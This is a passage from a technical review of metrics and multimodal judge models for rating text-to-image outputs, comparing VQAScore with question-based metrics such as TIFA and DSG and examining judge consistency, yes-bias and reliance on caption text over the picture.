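For the first three sets, the figure is the percentage chance that a picture people accepted as a match scores higher than one they rejected, so 50 is no better than guessing. VQAScore leads by only 1.6 to 3.4 points on these sets. For TIFA160, the 800 pictures from the TIFA test, the figure is a version of pairwise accuracy, and VQAScore leads by 12.1 points. On Pick-a-Pic, it leads by six pairs out of 100, which could be due to chance.

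*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of metric using newer models. Five open multimodal models rated the TIFA160 pictures each way. In the question-based version, each model wrote, filtered and answered its own multiple-choice questions. The figures are Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Judge model | Split into questions | VQAScore | Difference |
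|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.579 | 0.606 | +0.027 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.587 | 0.543 | −0.044 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 0.607 | 0.735 | +0.128 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.603 | 0.695 | +0.092 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.658 | 0.746 | +0.088 |

With 800 pictures, the three large differences are well beyond chance, but the two small ones are not. Kendall's tau favours the question-based version for both Llama and Molmo. Still, VQAScore was clearly better for the three models with the highest agreement, including the two newest. Chen and colleagues suggest that Molmo does better when it splits captions because it writes more informative questions. A model that splits a caption has to write good questions as well as read pictures well, so it can fail in more ways.

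The table also shows how much question-based scoring has improved. On the same pictures, the paper lists DSG with an older judge model at 0.571, while Qwen3-VL-32B reached 0.658 with questions it wrote itself. A 2023 result for TIFA or DSG therefore understates how well question-based scoring works now. However, the pictures are old and come from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and weaker generators, whose mistakes are often easy to spot.

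### Longer captions and very low scores

Chen and colleagues later used VQAScore in a system called MT2IE, which makes captions more complex in stages. The judge model writes a caption, scores the generator's picture, and then makes the caption harder by adding an object, an attribute or a position. The judge model still answers only one question about each picture.

The aim is to rank image generators with few captions. With Qwen3-VL-32B as judge, 20 captions written this way ranked eight generators with a Kendall's tau of 0.59 to 0.67 against the official rankings of three large benchmarks. VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 reached 0.44 to 0.65 on 20 captions drawn at random from those benchmarks. The first result is good for so few captions, but it measures agreement with other automatic scores, not with people.

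The experiment also shows a weakness of asking about the whole caption at once. Over five steps, the average caption grew from 16 to 47 words and the average VQAScore fell from 0.40 to 0.04. By then, most pictures presumably had at least one mistake, so the correct answer to "Does this figure show all of this?" was no. The probability of "Yes" can still be higher for a picture with one mistake than for a picture with six, but both probabilities are near zero and the difference is small. A checklist would give the picture with one mistake most of the points. Splitting the caption into separate questions may therefore work better for very long captions, though Chen and colleagues did not compare the two methods on these captions.

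To limit low scores, the judge model adapted the captions to each generator. It halved the complexity of the next caption if a picture scored below 0.2 and added at least two details if the picture scored above 0.8. This kept the share of scores at or below 0.1 near 30%, while under the fixed schedule that share reached 86% by 48 captions.

### No metric leads for every kind of caption

An average over many captions can hide large differences between captions. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a September 2025 paper by Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, compared 12 metrics on 2,400 generated pictures. (It shares its main title with the 2026 test of judge models involving hired photography professionals.) The pictures and human ratings come from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with eight caption categories. The figures are Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

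| Category | TIFA | DSG | VQAScore | Best of the 12 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.684 | 0.599 | 0.678 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.336 | 0.388 | 0.405 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.423 | 0.628 | 0.701 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| Positions in 2D | 0.311 | 0.328 | 0.533 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
| Positions in 3D | 0.195 | 0.427 | 0.339 | DSG, 0.427 |
| Other relations | 0.351 | 0.470 | 0.495 | HPS, 0.535 |
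| Counting | 0.526 | 0.469 | 0.473 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Complex captions | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.638 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

VQAScore beat DSG in seven of the eight categories and TIFA in six. It averages 0.53 across the categories, the highest of the 12 metrics, compared with 0.47 for DSG and 0.42 for TIFA. If the categories are equally large, each has only 300 pictures, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

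The pattern fits Lin and colleagues' argument fairly well. VQAScore's lead over DSG is large for complex captions (0.227), where small questions are most likely to lose the connections between parts. The best metric for colour is DA Score, which splits the caption into questions about objects and their attributes, and the best for counting is TIFA. Asking "What colour is the cat?" and "How many cats are there?" separately loses nothing. The results for position fit the argument less well, since VQAScore is far ahead in 2D but behind DSG in 3D.

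Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025) similarly write that question-splitting metrics match human judgement better than older metrics do but still don't fully capture how a caption's elements fit together.

Kasaei and colleagues also found that the scores of all the question-answering metrics, including VQAScore, cluster near 1. Such a metric can identify bad pictures but ranks good ones poorly, and this problem probably grows as generators improve.

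### Ordering pictures by their number of mistakes

Human ratings mix caption match with other things, such as how attractive the picture is. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) avoided using such ratings by building T2IScoreScore, a set of 165 captions. Each caption comes with several pictures whose mistakes they had counted. For a caption about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one picture might lack the fruit, and another might lack the fruit and also show a blue shirt. A good metric should give the second picture the lower score. The test never compares two pictures with one mistake each, because people might disagree about which mistake is worse.

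The figures below are average Spearman correlations between scores and mistakes, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The last column covers only captions for which the researchers collected mistakes that generators made on their own.

| Metric | All captions | Generators' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| TIFA with InstructBLIP | 0.765 | 0.716 |
| DSG with InstructBLIP | 0.790 | 0.620 |
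| TIFA with GPT-4V | 0.779 | 0.695 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 0.796 | 0.730 |

Splitting the caption brought only a modest gain over the CLIP score, although Saxon and colleagues estimate that it took around a million times as much computation with GPT-4V. On the generators' own mistakes, the gain nearly disappeared, and DSG with InstructBLIP did worse than the CLIP score. This is surprising because in the TIFA test, the CLIP score's correlation with human judgement was about half of TIFA's. The results probably differ because the TIFA test compares pictures for different captions, while T2IScoreScore compares only pictures for the same caption, and a CLIP score that is high for one caption may be low for another.

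The choice of judge model mattered far more than the choice between TIFA and DSG. DSG's correlation with human judgement ranged from 0.295 with Fuyu as the judge to 0.796 with GPT-4V. When both metrics used the same judge model, DSG did better in five of seven cases over all captions, but TIFA did better in five of seven on the generators' own mistakes. DSG's cleaner questions and dependency rule therefore gave no reliable advantage.

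Saxon and colleagues did not test VQAScore. They tested VIEScore, which reached only 0.378, but they used LLaVA-1.5 as the judge model instead of the much stronger GPT-4o. That figure alone understates how well the method can perform, since VIEScore with GPT-4o was the best one-pass method in Tu and colleagues' comparison.

### Splitting the rating into aspects

Splitting the rating into separate questions looks better when the alternative is a model that outputs one overall score. In *Human Preference-Aligned Concept Customization Benchmark via Decomposed Evaluation*, Ishikawa, Fujii and colleagues studied pictures that must show particular people from reference photos, for instance two people giving each other a high-five. Rating these pictures is harder than rating caption match because the faces, clothes and actions all have to be right.

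D-GPTScore has GPT-4o rate 18 aspects of a picture from 1 to 5, each in a separate request, and averages the ratings. The aspects include the number of people, facial similarity, interactions and sharpness. For comparison, twelve members of its developers' laboratory rated 720 pictures from six generators.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one overall score | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini, 18 aspects averaged | 0.68 | 0.59 |
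| GPT-4o, 18 aspects combined by linear regression | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, 18 aspects averaged | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Splitting the rating into separate questions raised the correlation with human judgement by 0.11, more than three standard errors, and brought the cheaper GPT-4o mini level with GPT-4o giving a single score. Part of the overall correlation comes from telling good generators from bad ones, which is easier than ranking pictures from one generator. But splitting also raised the Spearman correlation within five of the six generators, for example from 0.25 to 0.34 in one and from 0.42 to 0.54 in another.

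The simple average did better than weights fitted to human ratings. Ishikawa and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the generators differ so much that weights learned from some of them do not suit the others. The result is also consistent with averaging cancelling random errors, though the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of naming 18 criteria. Some requests also included enlarged sections of the picture, which help with small flaws whatever the question. The researchers never removed any of their 18 aspects to see whether the result changed, so their conclusion that the aspects are necessary and sufficient does not follow from the high correlation.

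### Sub-questions with image tools

*A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CIGEval, which gives the judge model tools to use with its questions. It covers seven tasks, including generating a picture from a caption and replacing an object in a photo. The judge model breaks each task into a few sub-questions, such as whether the edit left the background alone. For each sub-question, it can choose a tool that finds an object, darkens everything except the object, marks the pixels that differ between two pictures, or lists the objects and their attributes. The lowest sub-score becomes the overall score.

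In one example, a generator had to replace the glasses in a photo with a particular pair. VIEScore gave the result 0.7. CIGEval located and highlighted both pairs, found that they differed in shape and colour, and gave the result 0.3, close to the low human score.

With GPT-4o as the judge model, CIGEval had an average Spearman correlation of 0.4625 with human ratings, close to the 0.47 between human raters, but VIEScore already reached 0.4459 with the same model. CIGEval's gain over VIEScore was about 0.04 for combining several objects in one picture (0.493 against 0.452) and for following a control image such as an outline (0.540 against 0.497). For generating a picture from a caption, the gain was practically zero (0.503 against 0.499).

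Weaker models gained more from CIGEval. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.252 under VIEScore to 0.378 under CIGEval, mostly because of editing tasks where VIEScore's ratings barely correlated with people's. A tool that points to the right part of the picture probably helps most when the model would not find that part unaided.

CIGEval is also the closest of these methods to a staged conversation, since the judge model's input includes the results of earlier steps. But VIEScore already has sub-scores and takes the lowest one, so CIGEval's main addition is its tools. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool that finds objects, agreement fell from 0.726 to 0.638, and without the list of objects it fell to 0.647. These figures are much higher than the main result, so they must come from a different sample or calculation. The paper does not report a version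 with the sub-questions and no tools, which would have shown how much the questions contribute alone.

### Two changes at once

Splitting the judgement into several questions beat a single score for Ishikawa and colleagues but lost to a single question for Lin and colleagues. The studies differ in their tasks and in the kind of single request they used, which may explain the different results. GPT-4o stated a whole number from 1 to 10, while VQAScore uses a probability, which can take any value between 0 and 1. VQAScore and DSG therefore differ in two ways: whether the caption stays whole, and whether the evaluator uses a stated answer or a probability.

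| | The model states its answer | The evaluator reads a probability |
|---|---|---|
| One request about the whole | GPT-4o with one overall score | VQAScore |
| Several small questions | TIFA, DSG, D-GPTScore | B-VQA |

B-VQA, one of the 12 metrics that Kasaei and colleagues tested, splits the caption into objects with their attributes and combines the probabilities of the answers. Its correlation averaged 0.43 over the eight categories, compared with 0.53 for VQAScore. But B-VQA uses an older judge model, so this comparison does not show which method is better. The judge model can easily matter more than the method. On DrawBench, Lin and colleagues list another question-based metric, VQ2, at 52.8 with LLaVA-1.5 and 82.6 with PaLI-17B, a model with far more training data. The higher figure equals VQAScore's with InstructBLIP.

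An evaluator could separate the effect of splitting the caption from the effect of the scoring method by having one current model answer both DSG's questions and the whole-caption question about the same pictures. Both sets of answers would be scored once as yes or no and once as probabilities. If DSG matched VQAScore when it used probabilities, its lower agreement with human judgement would come from yes-or-no scoring rather than from splitting the caption. Testing stages would require another version, in which the model answers DSG's questions in one conversation, from objects to attributes to relations, and then answers the whole-caption question. Comparing the probability of "Yes" to that last question with and without the earlier answers in view would show whether they help.

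## Consistency between judges, and what the human raters were asked

Checklists may also produce more similar results across different judge models than scores do, and some evidence from image rating supports this. But consistent ratings can still be wrong. In the main studies that compared checklist answers with human ones, people answered the same checklists as the models, which makes the agreement between them hard to interpret.

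### Four judges and one checklist

Zheng and colleagues had four judge models rate pictures from four image generators, both by scoring each aspect of a picture, such as how well it followed the instruction, and by answering the yes/no questions of MDMR-Bench. On most aspects, the judges agreed with each other more when they answered the yes/no questions, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the researchers call the difference substantial.

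One likely reason is that judges use scales differently. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judge models with people who had rated written answers about images from 1 to 5. When a person gave an answer a 3, Phi-4-reasoning-vision gave it a 4 in 44.5% of cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it a 5 in 30.2%. A yes/no question removes this source of disagreement.

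The judges are also more consistent with each other because Gemini-3-Pro wrote the questions for all four. With scores, each judge decides which details matter, but a shared checklist makes them all examine the same ones. If each judge wrote its own questions, some of the extra consistency might disappear.

The judge receives the whole checklist in one request, rather than as fully separate questions, and is told to treat each decision as independent. Each aspect starts with two broad questions, such as whether the picture has high visual quality overall, followed by detailed ones, whereas staged questioning starts with simple details. An early "yes" to a broad question could influence the later answers, but the researchers did not test other orders.

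The choice of judge still affected the results. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini-3-Pro as judge, with the same questions and pictures, the overall score of one generator, Nano Banana Pro, fell from 85.1 to 81.2. The top three generators kept their places, but Seedream 5.0 dropped from fourth to sixth. The generators in fourth to sixth place were only about a point apart, too close for the shared checklist to produce the same order from both judges.

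### The same questions for people

Zheng and colleagues compared all four judges, not just Gemini-3-Pro, with people on the checklist. *TRACE-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did a similar test with 400 pictures that combine material from several reference images. Its questions cover four operations, such as keeping a person's identity or moving a pattern from one object to another. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores after the researchers combined the answers for each operation.

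| Judge model | MDMR-Bench, raw agreement | MDMR-Bench, kappa | TRACE-Bench, raw agreement | TRACE-Bench, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.3% | 0.642 | 86.8% | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 0.618 | 88.4% | 0.580 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 84.9% | 0.617 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.0% | 0.472 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 88.1% | 0.569 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | – | 85.4% | 0.554 |

The raw percentages overstate agreement because they include agreement by chance. TRACE-Bench gives no kappa, but if a judge and the human raters each said yes 80% of the time, a raw agreement of 87% would mean a kappa of 0.59. The gap between raw agreement and kappa varies a lot between datasets. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 text judges, raw agreement was higher than kappa by an average of 38.6 points on one benchmark and 10.4 on another.

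The correlations for TRACE-Bench are also modest, between 0.55 and 0.61, even though they come from combined answers. Averaging the four judges raised the correlation to 0.66, but raw agreement only to 88.6%.

A bigger problem is that in both studies people answered the same questions as the models. Suppose a generator draws a black cat on the hood of a white car, but the cat has six legs. People and judge models would agree perfectly, answering yes to all five questions about the cat, the car, their colours and the cat's position, although most people would presumably give the picture a poor overall rating. Agreement on checklist answers shows that the model can detect what people see, but not that the questions cover what people care about or that the scoring formula weights the answers as people would.

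MDMR-Bench reduces this risk with its broad questions, which make up half of the score for each aspect. But the researchers chose the weights of the five aspects by hand and did not check the resulting overall score against people's overall ratings. Five people with PhD-level expertise audited 2,962 of the questions and found only 37 that were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to answer. However, an audit of the existing questions can't show which ones are missing.

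One result suggests that the checklist's advantage may be smaller for agreement with people than for consistency between judges. When Gemini gave scores instead of answering questions, its alpha with human scores was 0.59, not far below its kappa of 0.64 on the checklist. The two statistics come from different kinds of ratings, so the comparison is rough. Comparing both methods with the same overall human ratings would have been more informative.

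The same problem affects the study by Tu and colleagues, in which staged questioning tied with VIEScore. Their human raters also followed the staged steps, so the staged procedure might have done worse against ratings that people gave without those steps.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by using two groups of people, one giving overall ratings without seeing any questions and the other answering the checklist. If the judge matched the second group much better than the first, the questions or the weights would probably be at fault.

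### Two human standards for the same pictures

In their study of cultural values in pictures, Lyu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the questions put to people can change the human standard. They compared two ways of finding evidence that a picture expresses a value, such as a need for certainty or a tolerance of ambiguity:

- In the first, three models read only a description of the scene and list in advance what would count as evidence. For a family meeting a relative's foreign partner, this might be a frown or a welcoming smile.
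- In the second, the models look at the finished picture and list the evidence they see in it.

In both methods, three models then check the listed evidence against the picture and vote. Human reviewers accepted or rejected each item on both lists for the same 60 pictures, and could add evidence that the models had missed. This produced two sets of human labels from the same people. The table shows the kappa between each method and each set of human labels over 720 judgements.

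| Method | Labels from the advance list | Labels from the picture-based list |
|---|---|---|
| Advance list | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Picture-based list | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Each method matched the labels from its own list much better than those from the other list. Testing the advance list only against its own labels would give a kappa of 0.58, twice its kappa against the other labels. The picture-based method looks better overall, but its advantage also depends on which labels are used as the standard.

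The choice of list changed what the human reviewers reported. On the value concerning uncertainty, they found support in 16 of 120 judgements with the advance list and in 33 with the picture-based list. They also agreed with each other less with the advance list (alpha of 0.44 against 0.62). Reviewers could add evidence, but this was evidently not enough to make the two sets of labels match.

The effect is probably smaller for caption match, because details such as the colour of a cat are easier to see than cultural values. It could be large for beauty or realism, where a list of questions has more influence on what people look for.

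### Judges that share a mistake

When the AI judges in the same study compared pairs of pictures, they agreed with each other far more than with people (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.15). As a consistency check, the researchers had required each model to give the same answer after the two pictures swapped places.

In 22 of the 30 pairs where most people saw a difference, the majority of the models chose the same picture as people did. Most of the disagreement between the models and people came from the pairs that people called equal.

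Judges can also miss the same things. With the picture-based list, a majority of the three models found support for a value in 202 judgements, and people agreed with 187 of them. But people found support in 286, so the models missed about a third. A similar fourth model would not help much if it overlooked the same evidence.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests the link between consistency and agreement with people more directly, though on text rather than images. Five judge models rated summaries, medical answers and conversations using either the original instructions or clearer ones. The researchers preregistered their comparisons. The clearer instructions increased agreement among the judges but not their agreement with people. This is a good reason not to treat the higher alpha in MDMR-Bench as a sign of more accurate ratings.

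The study also compared the clearer instructions with a version containing a random clause, presumably to check whether adding any text at all would raise consistency. Filler questions would be the equivalent control for staged ratings.

### How much a single score tells you

A judge model can give the same score on every run and still leave great uncertainty about what a person would say. Kumar and colleagues measured this uncertainty with conformal prediction, a method that turns a score into a range. It works as follows:

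1. The judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each of the five scores.
2. On half of the 5,717 human-rated examples, a small model learns which human scores tend to go with each pattern of probabilities.
3. The researchers set the ranges just wide enough to contain the human score in 90% of those examples.
4. They check the ranges on the other half.

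The scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, and the average range covered 2.85 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 3.13 for Phi-4-reasoning-vision. A range of three points might run from 1.5 to 4.5, which rules out few of the possible scores. The two open models always chose the most probable next word and would have given the same scores again, so random variation between runs did not cause their wide ranges.

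The width depended strongly on the material. For LLaVA-Critic, it was 2.08 points for answers about the aesthetics of images and 3.41 for answers about AI-generated images. On a separate set of 8,726 image captions, it was only 0.68. This result is encouraging because rating a caption against a picture is close to rating a picture against its caption. However, each caption's human score was an average over several people, while each written answer had a score from only one person. Some of the uncertainty about the answers must come from differences between people, and the study cannot separate those differences from the difficulty of the task.

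Kumar and colleagues conclude that the task and the quality of the human ratings matter more than the judge. Their results make this doubtful, because Phi-4's range on a sample of the same captions was 3.60 points, more than five times as wide as LLaVA-Critic's.

They also tested LLaVA-Critic with and without an analysis step before the score. The analysis slightly raised the correlation with people's scores, from 0.380 to 0.402, but lowered the share of exact matches from 33.9% to 32.2%. The clearest change was in the model's confidence. It gave more than 99% probability to one score in 51.4% of cases without the analysis and in 25.6% with it.

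The researchers argue that the lower confidence leads to narrower ranges, but do not report the ranges without the analysis step. Gemini had the narrowest ranges of the three judges even though it was this confident in 83% of cases. The analysis step therefore lowered the model's confidence in its scores, but there is little evidence that it made the scores more informative.

### Changing the words of the request

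In *Employing Vision-Language Models for Face Image Quality Assessment*, Sarıtaş, Onaran and colleagues (2026) had several open models rate photos of faces from 0 to 100, changing only the prompt. The first prompt asked for the quality of the image, the second for its utility to a face recognition model, and the third for its reliability in checking someone's identity. The fourth asked for a quality score and categories for sharpness, resolution, lighting and compression.

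Both the scores and how well they ranked the images could vary between prompts. Larger models produced more stable rankings than smaller ones, which were more sensitive to particular words. Small changes in wording may therefore be less of a problem with a strong judge, at least when only the ranking matters.

The study has no human ratings and instead counts a score as good if it identifies photos that cause face recognition errors. "Utility" and "quality" also mean slightly different things, so some of the variation between prompts may be legitimate.

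Its test with artificially damaged photos is at least as relevant to staged questioning. Larger models gave scores that were more consistent with the flaws they reported, but they also reported more flaws in clean photos. Similarly, the final score in a staged rating can follow logically from earlier answers that are wrong.

### What a consistency test should vary

A useful test would keep the pictures fixed, repeat the ratings, and vary the wording, question order and judge model. The three main projects on staged ratings have tested very little of this.

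| What to vary | What it would show | What the staged experiments did |
|---|---|---|
| Run | How much the final score changes by chance | *X-IQE* repeated only its first rating |
| Wording | Whether an equivalent question gives a different score | None compared reworded stages |
| Order of the questions | Whether the sequence itself affects the score | None shuffled the stages |
| Judge model | Whether the result depends on one model | Tu and colleagues used two judges, but compared them with people and not with each other |

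*MLLM-as-a-Judge* also repeated its ratings, but not with the added reasoning steps. *MJ1* trained its judge to give the same verdict when two responses were swapped, which is different from changing the order of the questions.

Testing a judge's consistency requires running it repeatedly on the same material. Zheng and colleagues ran part of MDMR-Bench three times, but they generated new pictures each time, so the changes in the scores come from both the generator and the judge. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) has a better design, in which Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 105 finished reports, containing text and images, five times each. The overall alpha was 0.71 for the reports from one model and 0.60 for those from another. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives 0.67 as the conventional minimum for acceptable reliability, and only the first result meets it.

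Consistency varied widely between parts of the scoring, which the overall figures do not show. One part had an alpha of 0.97 or more for both sets of reports, while another had 0.28 and 0.15. Even on a yes/no question, one pass-or-fail check, two runs on the same report agreed only 73.3% of the time. An evaluator should therefore measure consistency at each stage as well as in the final score.

The variation between identical runs also provides a baseline for the other tests. If rewording a question changes the final score by 0.9 points on average, but rerunning the same conversation changes it by 0.8, the wording has little effect of its own. Without the repeated runs, an evaluator might attribute the whole 0.9 points to the wording.

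Such a test can be done with a manageable number of requests. Three runs, three wordings, two orders and three judges make 54 combinations, so testing them all on 200 pictures, with five prompts per conversation, takes 54,000 requests. Changing one thing at a time from a standard version takes eight conversations per picture (the standard one, two repeats, two rewordings, one new order and two other judges), or 8,000 requests. This smaller design would miss combined effects, such as an order that matters only for a weak judge, but it would cover all four rows of the table.

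## Tests of whether the questions steer the answer

Questions can change a judge model's rating without improving its perception of the picture. This can happen in at least four ways, shown here with the picture of a grey cat beside a white car, captioned "a black cat standing on the hood of a white car".

| Route | What could happen with the cat picture |
|---|---|
| Caption leakage | The model reports a black cat because the caption mentions one |
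| Yes-bias | The model answers yes to "Is the cat standing on the hood?", as it would for almost any picture |
| Anchoring | The model gives the picture 9 out of 10 for realism, and its caption-match score then rises too |
| Questions fitted to the labels | The evaluator knows that people marked the picture down for the cat's position, and asks "Isn't the cat on the ground?" |

Caption leakage, yes-bias and a high anchor would all raise this picture's score. The higher score is wrong here, but it would look accurate if the picture matched its caption. Researchers have measured all three effects, mostly in checklists, question answering and judgements of text. None of them tested staged ratings of pictures, so their results show that these errors could occur there, but not how often they do. Tu and colleagues came closest to a direct test, finding that agreement dropped when GPT-4o could see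 the caption while answering questions about the picture.

### Answering from the text

Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, examined the CLIP score and three question-based metrics: TIFA, DSG and VPEval (which also uses tools such as an object detector). They scored real photos and images from several generators, then changed one part of the metrics at a time.

| Change | Effect on the question-based scores |
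|---|---|
| A random picture replaces the right one | Very large drop |
| The words of each question appear in random order | Clear drop |
| CLIP picks the answers instead of a multimodal model | Drop of about the same size as with shuffled words |
| A text-only model answers without any picture | Slightly lower than the full metric |

The first result shows that the metrics depend on the picture. The last one shows that a model can get a high score without the picture, because the questions usually make the expected answer obvious. For example, if a caption mentions a cat, the question is "Is there a cat?" and the right answer is yes.

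Ross and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the multimodal model may not be strictly necessary, because their test compared average scores, not agreement with people. A text-only model gives every picture with the same caption the same score, so for the caption "a black cat" it cannot rank a picture of a black cat above one of a grey cat. The test does show that a high average score is poor evidence that the pictures are good.

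Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied what happens when text contradicts the picture. They used 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer, and a false sentence that supported the answer common sense would suggest. Six models then answered the questions in several ways, including these three:

- **Together.** The model receives the picture and the false sentence in one request, with an instruction to give the picture priority.
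- **Two stages, text visible.** The model describes the picture with the sentence in view. A second request then asks it to answer from the description and the sentence.
- **Two stages, text hidden.** The procedure is the same, but the model does not see the sentence until the second request.

| Model | Together | Two stages, text visible | Two stages, text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
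| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

Describing the picture in a separate first step raised accuracy for five of the six models, even when the false sentence was shown. This is some of the best evidence for including a description stage. Hiding the sentence raised accuracy by another 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered Kimi K2.5's by about 5 points.

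Some of the gain probably comes from the instructions. The second request told the model to prefer a confident description over the sentence, and in these cases the picture was always right. A stronger instruction to trust the picture, without stages, raised GPT-5.1 to 50.5%.

The 7.9% is also close to a worst case. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 got 68.0% right with everything together and 85.0% with the text hidden. On that set, three of the four models tested did better with everything together. How badly the text misleads a model therefore depends heavily on who wrote it.

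In a caption-match rating, the model's task is to check the caption against the picture. In the experiment, the sentence was presented as information about the picture, which gave the model more reason to treat it as true. Caption leakage may therefore be weaker in image rating than in the experiment.

### Judges that neglect the picture

In 2024, GPT-4V could choose between written answers almost as well without the image as with it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with other judges. On the same benchmark, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.45% to 65.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.92% to 64.94%. LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without the image.

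The researchers attribute this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more detail, whether or not the detail is true. They had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which of two answers was more informative, then compared the models' accuracy as judges on pairs where people preferred that answer and pairs where they didn't. Accuracy was lower on the second kind of pair, by 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answer length explains only part of the gap, which was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o after the researchers equalized the lengths.

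The judges often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, but chose the wrong answer when judging. Zou and colleagues therefore added a stage in which the judge corrects the candidate answers against the picture, then compares them with the corrected version. This improved performance by up to 9.8%. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, by contrast, agreement fell when the added steps included having the judge write its own answer. A corrected version of the candidates may be a fairer standard than an independent answer.

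Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge identifies a detail correctly but fails to use it. They took correct written answers and changed a visual detail, such as a colour or the number of objects. They counted an error when the judge did not rate the original above the altered version. They also asked the judge about the detail directly.

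| Judge model | Errors where it also got the detail wrong | Errors where it got the detail right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge after training on altered answers | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

So in more than half of the errors, the judge could identify the detail. The equivalent in a staged rating would be a model that reports a grey cat and still gives the picture an 8. Park and colleagues asked about the detail separately from the judgement, so their experiment does not show whether having the answer in view during the judgement would have prevented the error. If it would, that would be a strong argument for stages.

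Models vary widely in how much they rely on the picture when judging. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score written answers from 1 to 10, then score them again with the picture replaced by a black image or an unrelated one. The scores should have fallen close to 1, because the new image didn't support the answers. The researchers measured each fall as a share of the largest possible fall, so an answer that dropped from 9 to 7 would get (9 − 7) / (9 − 1) = 0.25.

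| Judge model | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning off | 0.539 | 0.973 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 |

When GPT-5.1 was the judge, an answer that first scored 9 typically still scored between 6 and 7 with an unrelated picture. This is a poor result for a late-2025 model, and general ability doesn't explain it, since Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 passed the same test easily. An evaluator should therefore run this check on the exact model that will do the rating.

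Adding accurate text changed the scores much less. When Lee and colleagues appended a detailed description of the picture to the question, GPT-5.1's scores changed by the equivalent of about 0.6 points on an answer that first scored 8. Repeating the run without the description would probably produce some of that change.

All three studies used written answers, which give a judge something other than the picture to rely on. In an image rating, the only text is the caption, the questions and the model's own replies. The risk is probably smaller when the judge sees no caption and larger when earlier stages have produced several paragraphs about the picture.

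### Answering yes

Question-based metrics are especially vulnerable to yes-bias because the expected answer is nearly always "yes". Ross and colleagues found that "yes" was correct for 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions on COCO captions, 99.2% of VPEval's and all of DSG's. A program that always answered "yes" would therefore give any picture a perfect DSG score. In TIFA's multiple-choice questions, the first option was correct 94.0% of the time.

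The judge model in that study did not behave like such a program. It must have answered no fairly often, because real photos paired with their own captions scored only 79.2 out of 100 on DSG. Scores also tended to be lower for COCO captions that produced more questions, with correlations of −0.92 or stronger. This distorts comparisons between pictures with different captions, though not between pictures with the same caption.

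*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measures the models' bias towards answering yes with pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ slightly in either the picture or the question, so that the right answer is yes for one and no for the other. A model that always answers yes gets half the prompts right, but never both prompts in a pair. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023.

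| Test | Yes is correct | Model answers yes | Single prompts right | Complete pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 53.4% | 7.4% |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.6% | 9.8% |
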